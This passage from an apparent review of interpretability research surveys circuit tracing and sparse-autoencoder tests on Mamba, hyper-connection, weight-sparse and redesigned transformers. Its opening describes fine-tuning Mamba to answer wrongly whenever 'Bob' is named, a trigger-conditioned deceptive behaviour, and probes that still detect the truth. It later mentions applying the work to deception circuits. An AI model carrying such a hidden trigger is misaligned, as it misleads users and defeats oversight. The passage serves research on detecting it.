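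For the third test, they fine-tuned Mamba to answer incorrectly when a prompt mentioned Bob and correctly when it mentioned Alice. Most linear probes trained on easy questions with Alice could still detect the right answers to hard questions with Bob. These probes ranked a true example above a false one more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Researchers need little design knowledge to steer or probe a model, since they only have to know where to record a vector or add one. Tracing a circuit takes more. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, gave a 48-layer Mamba model a harder version of the two-name task from GPT-2 small. The prompts name three people and repeat two of them, and the model has to give the third, which it did about 96 per cent of the time. The input $x_j$ to a layer is a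 sum that includes the output $o_i$ of every earlier layer, so they could test one connection by replacing a single term:

$$x_j \;\to\; x_j-o_i+o_i' ,$$

where $o_i'$ is the earlier layer's output on a prompt with a different name. They also used a faster approximation. If $M$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right name, the replacement changes $M$ by roughly $(o_i'-o_i)^\top\nabla_{x_j}M$, so gradients give an estimate for every connection at once. Both formulas rely on the residual sum, and neither mentions attention.

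Several experiments pointed to layer 39 as a bottleneck. Its convolution shifts each name one position forward, and its state-space model then carries the names to the end of the prompt. When the researchers subtracted the average vector for one name at this layer and added the average for another, the model ranked the new name above the old one more than 95 per cent of the time. They explained only part of the circuit and did not establish what the layers before and after this one do.

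They did need to know Mamba's own design to know that information can move between positions only through the convolution or the state. Their model differed slightly from that design, in which the convolution reaches three tokens back. Its weights for the third token back were always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code.

Mamba has no QK or OV circuits, but researchers can construct something similar. If we substitute the formula for $h_t$ into itself repeatedly, the output becomes

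$$y_t = D\,x_t+\sum_{s\le t}\Big[c_t^\top\big(a_t\odot a_{t-1}\odot\cdots\odot a_{s+1}\odot b_s\big)\Big]\,x_s .$$

The number in square brackets acts as an attention weight from position $t$ to position $s$. Ali and colleagues extracted matrices of these numbers, called "hidden attention" matrices, from Mamba in 2024. Unlike softmax weights, the numbers don't have to add up to one, and each channel has its own set. They also tend to shrink with distance. If every entry of $a$ is 0.9, about 12 per cent of a signal remains after 20 tokens.

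### Similar features and a similar circuit

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared what a transformer and a Mamba model had learned. They chose Pythia-160M and a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, which have the same tokeniser and learned from the same collection of text. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of both, ran a million tokens through them, and looked for the Mamba feature whose activity best matched each Pythia feature. To judge the result, they repeated the search under easier conditions:

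| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features of a second Pythia model, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Features from a second SAE on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore reduced the similarity between features only slightly more than training the same architecture again did. Neurons, unlike features, showed almost no similarity. Matching features appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 5 of Pythia's 12 layers usually matched one near layer 10 of Mamba's 24.

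The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Features for the same token activate at the same places in a text, so they will match whatever else the two networks have learned. More complex features matched less closely, with correlations mostly between 0.3 and 0.8, although the paired features often seemed to share a theme. None of the comparisons used an untrained network, which could have shown how much of the similarity comes from the text alone.

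Wang and colleagues also traced how Mamba continues a repeated sequence. When "lamp" appears again after "lamp green coat", a transformer's induction head relies on a record, left at "green" by an earlier head, that "lamp" came before. In Mamba, the convolution in layer 17 combines "lamp" and "green" one position later, at "coat". The model stores the result in its state and retrieves "green" from it at the second "lamp". Wang and colleagues regard this as the same algorithm, though they compared the circuits by eye. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso saw the same one-position delay with names. Mamba's equations would let it store "green" immediately, and neither team can explain why it doesn't.

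These results suggest that the plan of an induction circuit comes mainly from the task and the text, and that the architecture determines which parts carry it out. But Mamba shares much with transformers, including the residual stream, the tokens and the training loss, so the comparison measures how much the methods depend on attention heads rather than on design knowledge as a whole.

Hybrid models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2, contain both attention layers and state-space layers. From the equations, researchers have reason to expect the attention layers to do most of the retrieval, meaning finding an exact item earlier in the text, because a state-space layer's fixed-size state cannot keep everything. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) removes parts of several hybrids to test the strongest version of this idea, that the state-space layers contribute nothing to retrieval.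 If that is true, researchers could study retrieval in these models with the tools they already have for attention heads. General methods may still be the better choice for state-space layers. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) scores groups of dimensions by how strongly they carry information about a task. Groups found with SAEs score 0.87, groups found with probes score 0.82, and groups that reflect state-space mechanisms in particular score only 0.50.

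### Changing the residual sum

Because Mamba keeps the residual stream, it can't show what researchers would lose without one. Some recent transformers do change the stream. Hyper-connections replace it with several parallel streams. If the rows of $X_\ell$ are the streams at layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what the layer computes, then

$$X_{\ell+1}=H_{\text{res}}X_\ell+H_{\text{post}}^\top F_\ell\big(H_{\text{pre}}X_\ell\big).$$

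$H_{\text{pre}}$ mixes the streams into one vector for the layer to read, $H_{\text{post}}$ distributes the layer's output among them, and $H_{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams with each other. In the manifold-constrained version, every row and column of $H_{\text{res}}$ adds up to one. Adding all the streams together then gives

$$\mathbf 1^\top X_{\ell+1}=\mathbf 1^\top X_\ell+\Big(\sum_s H_{\text{post},s}\Big)F_\ell\big(H_{\text{pre}}X_\ell\big),$$

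so the total still behaves like an ordinary residual stream, with a weight on each layer's output. But layers read a mixture and not the total. What one layer receives from another depends on all the mixing in between, which can vary with the text, so virtual weights are no longer fixed products of two weight matrices.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a model of this kind with 781 million parameters and four streams, because nobody had released one. Most interpretability tools assume a single stream, so they designed a new test. They set two streams to zero at some layer, measured how much the model's predictions changed, and then restored one of the two:

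$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\text{change with one stream restored}}{\text{change with both removed}} .$$

After Peng and colleagues removed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 recovered 82 per cent on average, and restoring stream 1 recovered 67 per cent. The streams had scored as similar on a standard measure, so that measure would have been a poor guide to which one the model uses. The model was weak, answering only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly, so they could not run the usual tests of factual recall.

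Training may also leave much of the new design unused. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) trained one sparse dictionary on all the streams of a model and found that, from layer 4 onwards, most features were concentrated in a single stream. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) found little evidence of a dominant stream in fine-tuned models, but reported that many layers hardly mixed the streams. When streams hardly mix, each is close to an ordinary one, and researchers can apply the logit lens to each separately, as that study did. They could not have known from the equations that this would be reasonable.

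Other variants would require further changes to the tools. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets groups of heads in the same layer read different mixtures of the streams, and reports 35 per cent more efficient training than with a standard transformer. In the 2021 algebra, all the heads in a layer read the same vector, so anyone using it on such a model would have to add the mixing weights for each group. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams on different objectives, so researchers would know something about a stream's role before analysing the model.

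Attention Residuals, which *Depth Memory* (2026) credits to the Kimi Team, give up the plain sum. Each layer instead reads a weighted average of the token's embedding $v_0$ and the outputs $v_1,v_2,\dots$ of the earlier layers:

$$\text{input}_\ell=\sum_{i<\ell}\alpha_{\ell,i}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{\ell,i}=\frac{\exp\big(q_\ell^\top\,\mathrm{norm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j<\ell}\exp\big(q_\ell^\top\,\mathrm{norm}(v_j)\big)} .$$

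The vector $q_\ell$ is a learned parameter of the layer, but the weights $\alpha$ depend on the text because the outputs do. To trace paths, researchers would have to record these weights on a prompt and hold them fixed, as they already do with attention patterns. The logit lens is harder to adapt because there is no running total to read halfway through. Researchers would have to choose how to weight the outputs so far, and different choices could give different predictions.

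In return, the model has an explicit number for how much each layer draws on each earlier one, though this number may not measure the earlier layer's importance. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) tested a version that groups layers into blocks and found that the average weight on a source often differed sharply from the effect of interfering with it. Heavy attention to the first token of a text can also mislead researchers about that token's importance.

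### A transformer that has learned nothing

An untrained transformer has the complete design and random weights. If an interpretability method gives equally good results on it, those results are not evidence of anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

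| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | learned | random, with the same mean and variance as the learned ones |
| Fully randomised | random, matched in the same way | random, matched in the same way |
| Before training | the model's actual starting values | the model's actual starting values |
| Noise control | a new random vector every time a token occurs | learned |

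They trained an SAE on the residual stream at many layers of each version and sampled 100 features from each SAE. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature from texts that activated it. Then, given texts with certain tokens marked, it used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens.

In the largest model, explanations of features from the randomised versions scored about as well as those from the trained one, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. Measures of SAE reconstruction quality were often similar too. Only the noise control scored near chance, although it had the transformer's full design and all its learned layers. Unlike the randomised versions, it had no consistent vector for each token, so the easily explained features probably came from the text and not from the architecture.

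Random layers can pass this structure on. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, $x=Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, which has new directions but the same sparse $z$, so a sparse dictionary can still describe it well. In toy experiments, small random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues did not settle whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in transformers.

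They also found a difference that the scores did not show. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of $\log 8$, or about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the randomised models it stayed lower, and many features responded to only one or a few tokens.

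Some researchers objected that this explains the whole result. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant argued that "active on this token" is the easiest explanation to write and to check, so random networks score well for a trivial reason. Another blamed the way researchers evaluate SAEs and expected features from random networks to look much worse on inspection. Bricken and colleagues had tried random weights on their one-layer model in 2023. They found many single-token features there too, and could make little sense of the others. Heap and colleagues agree that SAEs may find more in trained models, but claim that a high average score doesn't show it.

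The score may be unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied how the language models write and grade explanations, and found that the scores depend on these choices as well as on the features. This makes a small score gap between a trained and a random network in one study hard to compare with a gap in another.

A later control keeps the transformer trained and makes parts of the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values, and in another they fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. In a third, the directions could move, but their cosine with the random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above. These restricted SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones:

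| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it may sound. Up to 36 per cent of the squared length of a direction with a cosine of 0.8 can still be learned, and training could freely set when the feature is active. Even so, Korznikov and colleagues' result makes it hard to treat good scores as proof that an SAE has found the model's own features. Their result is about the interpretation method, while Heap and colleagues' is about the network, and neither is much evidence that the features come from the transformer's design.

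### A chip that engineers already understand

Researchers can also test their methods on a system whose workings they know. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied popular data analysis methods from neuroscience to a classical microprocessor. Engineers understand such a chip at every level, and the researchers could run any experiment on it, but the methods still failed to explain how it processes information. For example, if removing one transistor stops a certain game from starting, an investigator might call it the transistor for that game, when it is part of an adding circuit that the game needs.

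Lillicrap and Kording later argued that people can grasp a network's design but not what it learns. The chip study suggests that knowing the design is useful. A chip's design corresponds to a transformer's architecture, and the game it runs corresponds to the weights. Jonas and Kording had the chip's complete wiring diagram and simulated the chip from it, but the neuroscience methods failed to reveal how the parts are organised by function. Transformer researchers know much of the equivalent from the start, such as which parts move information between positions. However, the study provides little evidence about whether someone who knows how a chip is organised could work out an unknown program.

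### Transformers with a known algorithm

To test whether an interpretability method recovers the right program, researchers need transformers whose program they already know. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns readable code into transformer weights. For example, if the code says to copy the previous token, a compiler can write a head whose QK circuit picks out the previous position and whose OV circuit copies the token there. A researcher can then hide the code, apply an interpretability method to the weights and compare the result with the code.

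Compiled weights don't look much like trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore provides 86 small transformers trained by gradient descent to follow known algorithms, most of them from Tracr. During training, the researchers swap a component's activations between two inputs and require the output to change as it would in the known program. Unlike an earlier form of this training, theirs reliably produced the intended circuit, because it also penalises components outside the circuit that affect the output.

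The benchmark compares automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC works backwards from the output, testing one connection at a time and removing those that have little effect. Edge attribution patching, which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso applied to Mamba, uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. Subnetwork probing learns which components or connections to keep. ACDC recovered the true circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing did, and a refined version of edge attribution patching did about as well as ACDC. Researchers can therefore have some confidence in the faster gradient method, at least on networks like these.

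InterpBench acknowledges that its models are very small and that each contains only one algorithm, whereas a language model handles many subtasks at once. It still calls itself a worst-case test, because a method that fails here will not give faithful results on the most advanced models. It is reasonable to reject methods on this basis, but passing so simple a test is much weaker evidence that a method will work on those models. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, one type of SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. When some were much rarer than others, as in real text, the same type recovered only 43 per cent and the three other types recovered 7 to 9 per cent, although all four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance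 in the activations.

Compiled circuits also suit methods based on the transformer's design, because the compiler assigns each step of a program to particular heads or MLP layers. A method that searches among heads and MLP layers therefore starts with the right units. We can't assume the same for a language model trained on ordinary text.

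## Networks redesigned to be easier to read

Researchers can also change the transformer's design so that training produces a network that is easier to interpret. This could help more than knowing the design alone, because the design can affect whether gradient descent lines features up with individual neurons or spreads them across many. But the result is a different network, so what researchers learn from it may not apply to the models people use.

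### Neurons that compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made an early attempt with MLP layers. A standard activation function acts on each neuron separately. They replaced it with the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which makes neurons compete:

$$\operatorname{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}},$$

where $x$ lists the inputs to all the neurons in the layer. Suppose a layer has four neurons and a feature produces the input (4, 0, 0, 0). The output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so the feature passes through almost unchanged. If the feature is spread evenly as (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, the output is only (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A network with this function therefore has a reason to give a feature its own neuron.

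On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller, as one would expect if superposition lets a network store more features. When Elhage and colleagues added a layer normalisation after the activation function, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary ones.

The researchers looked at the passages on which each neuron was most active, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest responses. The redesign raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to 60 per cent in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 per cent in the 64-layer model. It was especially useful in the first MLP layer, where the researchers had previously made almost no progress. There they now found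 separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

However, the added normalisation also let features stay spread over several neurons despite the competition. For example, if a feature is spread over four neurons as (1, −1, 1, −1), SoLU reduces it to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), but layer normalisation subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and restores (1, −1, 1, −1). The softmax's denominator scales every neuron's output by the same factor, which the normalisation then cancels, so the network would compute the same thing if each neuron had the activation function $x e^{x}$. The competition therefore changes the activations researchers inspect before the normalisation, but not what the rest of the network receives.

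Elhage and colleagues found signs that features were hidden in this way. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples of its activity and found many more that didn't fit this pattern after the normalisation than before it, mostly where the neuron was weakly active. The check was informal, and he knew which examples came from before the normalisation and which from after. The researchers still considered SoLU an improvement, but they later lost confidence in their measure of interpretability. A neuron's strongest responses may all have one meaning while its weaker ones have many, and a design that favours large activations can make this more likely.

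### Setting nearly all weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections instead, by training transformers in which most weights are exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so it can't take part in many overlapping features. The network also has few connections to spare for spreading one concept over many neurons.

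They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code with the usual cross-entropy loss. After each optimiser step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero at the end. They also set about three-quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network.

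They used what they knew about the training loss to make one exception. Storing bigram statistics would have used up many of the few available weights, so they added a full table of bigram scores directly to the output. The table has many entries, but each has a simple meaning.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues divided the model into much smaller parts than heads or layers. A node is a single neuron, one coordinate of a head's queries, keys or values, or one coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. For each node $i$, they learned a switch $m_i$ that is either 1 or 0:

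$$x_i' = m_i x_i+(1-m_i)\,\bar x_i,\qquad \text{minimise}\quad L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_i m_i .$$

A switched-off node keeps its average value $\bar x_i$ from the training text, whatever the input. The first part of the objective rewards good task performance, and the second penalises large circuits. Since a switch has no useful gradient, they used a smooth approximation to decide which way to move it. They usually stopped at a task loss of 0.15, where the circuit gives the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

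Gao and colleagues tested 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. On average, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in an ordinary dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

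Making a model sparser without changing its size gave smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss. Making it wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and a lower loss. The wider model spreads the same number of non-zero weights over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer. But the researchers have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability.

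### Quotation marks and brackets

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as a key to find the opening mark and the second's as a value to copy its type. The main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues think someone might have understood the circuit without knowing the task beforehand.

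Another circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head attends about equally to every earlier token and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. A later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Because softmax weights add up to one, the same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer list. If the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05.

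Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as a flat one, and it did. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. The long-list error occurred in the extracted circuit, the whole sparse model, and dense models of similar ability. These predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size. Knowing the softmax formula let the researchers make these predictions, but only after they had discovered what the head was averaging.

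They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The bracket circuit was much harder to separate from the rest of the network. Its main components had 283 edges connecting them to other parts of the network, and there were 1,217 more edges on components they left out of the explanation. Some nodes in the sparse models also remain polysemantic. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in dense models. In Turner and colleagues' tiny dense transformer, by contrast, tens of millions of virtual weights were useful and many others were interference.

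### Small circuits that mislead

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, though this was less clear on a task about question marks. Drori then tested whether the circuits described what the models did.

One task was to complete sentences such as "when mia was at the park," with "she" or "he", and about 10 nodes were enough to do it. Drori then replaced the correct answers with nonsense: "when" for a female name and "is" for a male name. The same pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The model had never learned this task, so the method had built a solution by choosing which parts of the model to switch off.

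Even a circuit for the real task could work differently from the original model. One head attended strongly to the name in the original model but equally to every word in the pruned circuit. The circuit still answered correctly only because its remaining value nodes responded to names and almost nothing else. In other circuits, pruning changed what a node meant. For example, one node responded positively to male names in the original model but negatively to female names after pruning.

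Drori also ran a version of the two-name task in which the right pronoun refers to the first person. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the answer is "him". A circuit can produce this answer from the first person's gender or from the opposite of the second person's. Drori pruned on sentences with one male and one female name, where both rules work, and then tested the circuits on sentences with two names of the same gender. The model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent on these sentences, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that gave it a probability of almost zero. Those circuits used the second rule, which the model could not have been relying on.

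Layer normalisation was part of the problem. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 to the score for the right answer, and normalisation divides the total by 20, giving 0.5. If pruning leaves only one of these nodes and shrinks the whole vector so that the divisor is 2, the result is still 0.5, and the one node appears to contribute as much as all ten did. When Drori fixed the divisors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. They also generalised better to new sentences in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.

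Drori concluded that the pruning method is flawed, but didn't conclude the same of weight-sparse training. One important difference from OpenAI's experiments was that Drori set discarded nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages might have been more faithful. A commenter was surprised that zero gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite. Using averages still wouldn't remove the basic problem, which is that a search for the smallest successful circuit doesn't favor circuits that work as the model does. Gao and colleagues had warned that their test of faithfulness was imperfect.

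Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, explained that a search over many nodes can remove some whose effects happen to cancel. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to switch off, since a circuit that contains everything the task needs should work whichever of them are on. The adversary must make one choice for a whole batch of examples, because otherwise it could break even a correct circuit by exploiting noise in individual examples. Until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter test, the sixteenfold difference in circuit size is less certain than the explanation of the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted errors in the unpruned model.

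### Removing layer normalisation

Researchers have removed layer normalisation from transformers after training. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, gradually removed the normalisation layers from GPT-2 small while continuing to train it on 500 million tokens. Baroni and Schaeffer (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did the same for every size of GPT-2. In the largest, GPT-2 XL, the loss rose by 0.03, so the model gave the correct token about 3 per cent less probability on average. The amount of text needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters, which suggests that the method could work on larger models.

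Without the varying divisor, some of the algebra from 2021 becomes exact. One component's large output no longer shrinks the direct contributions of the others. The scores of GPT-2 small become exactly the sum of the direct contributions from its embedding, heads and MLP layers, and virtual weights no longer change in size from one text to another. Researchers still can't add up indirect effects this way, because attention and the MLP layers remain non-linear.

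The edited model differs slightly from the one researchers set out to understand. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons", which are thought to lower the model's confidence by making the residual vector longer, so that the final normalisation shrinks all the scores. Baroni and Schaeffer confirmed that these neurons are inactive in the models without normalisation, so someone studying only those models would miss this mechanism. But because both versions come from the same trained weights, it is easier to check whether an explanation applies to the original than it is with a sparse model trained from scratch.

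### Dividing the residual stream

Hyper-connections add parallel streams to improve performance. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, divided the stream for interpretability instead. In their design, the vector at each position is the sum of two parts,

$$x=x_t+x_e .$$

The token stream $x_t$ starts as the token's embedding, and only attention adds to it. The context stream $x_e$ starts at zero, and only the MLP layers add to it. Both kinds of layer can read the sum of the two streams, but attention heads copy values only from the token stream. Researchers can therefore tell which kind of layer wrote a vector by which stream it is in.

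Kerce and Fox also limited how heads share information. They divided the stream into as many channels as there are heads. In their recommended version, the attention layers can pass information between channels only by multiplying a whole channel by one number. For a model with six heads and 516 dimensions, this reduces the value or output matrix from 266,256 numbers to 36, few enough for a person to read as a table. They compared four versions, all with two streams:

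| Mixing between channels | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.42 | – |
| One number per pair of heads in attention, unrestricted in MLP layers | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| None in attention, unrestricted in MLP layers | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| None in either | 2.62 | 8% |

These figures don't include the increase in loss from dividing the stream. In a separate comparison, the loss was 2.58 with a single stream and 2.67 with two, about 3 per cent higher. The recommended design's loss is therefore probably more than 2.5 per cent above an ordinary transformer's, but the two experiments used different vocabularies and lengths of training, so their results can't simply be added.

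In a further version, the token stream stays fixed at its original embedding. Each head therefore copies only information about the token itself, not information that an earlier head moved there. This rules out the two-step "virtual" heads that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021, although earlier layers can still affect where a head attends. Freezing the stream did not raise the loss (2.66 compared with 2.67), so such heads seem to have contributed little to these models' performance.

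There is less evidence that the models are easier to understand. When heads could not share information in attention, one head attended to the person or thing that a pronoun or description referred to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 30 per cent for heads in the unrestricted model. Kerce and Fox also sharpened attention after training so that heads attended almost entirely to one token. The loss rose by 16 to 27 per cent, which they take as a sign that the models had learned discrete algorithms. But it rose by 20 per cent with unrestricted mixing too, so the test doesn't show that restricting the heads helped.

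The stream names can also mislead. Attention heads write information from other words into the "token" stream. The design therefore determines which components write there, but not what the vectors mean. Kerce and Fox have tested the design only on small models (about 29 million parameters) trained on school materials, and they did not trace a complete circuit.

### Readable models and deployed ones

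Developers of the strongest models have little reason to accept a large loss of performance. Elhage and colleagues made equal performance a condition for SoLU because they expected companies to resist spending millions of dollars more on a model whose only advantage was being easier to interpret. Weight-sparse models are far more expensive. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model cost $100 million to train, its sparse equivalent would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Gao and colleagues expect improvements but doubt that such models will ever reach the frontier. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the method's developers says they accept the downside of having to train a new model because the resulting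 circuits are so clean.

The better argument for sparse models is that researchers might learn from them what to look for in dense ones. Gao and colleagues would like to build a series of sparse models, up to GPT-3's level of ability. This would help if sparse and dense models use the same basic circuits. The bracket error that both kinds make is encouraging, as are the similar features in Pythia and Mamba. But two networks can make the same error for different reasons, and in modular addition even a small change to attention altered how a network responded to its inputs.

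Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them before every attention and MLP layer. The training rewarded good predictions when a computation began in one model and finished in the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The translated signal clearly influences the dense model, but this doesn't show that the dense model computes it in the same way.

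Bridges might be feasible for a narrow and important subject, such as deception or the refusal of harmful requests. When leogao (2025) announced the work on an online forum, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked how it would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve much more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large even under optimistic assumptions, and people may need automated tools to read them. Capable models may also do some things in ways that have no simple description, in which case a sparser design would not provide one.

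Researchers may also need redesigned models less than they once thought, since Arora and colleagues can trace sparse circuits through the neurons of ordinary models. If that approach passes strict tests of faithfulness, it has a large practical advantage, because it explains the model people are using. The commenter who proposed the adversarial test suspected, but had not checked, that circuits built from ordinary neurons might have the same problem as the pruned sparse ones.
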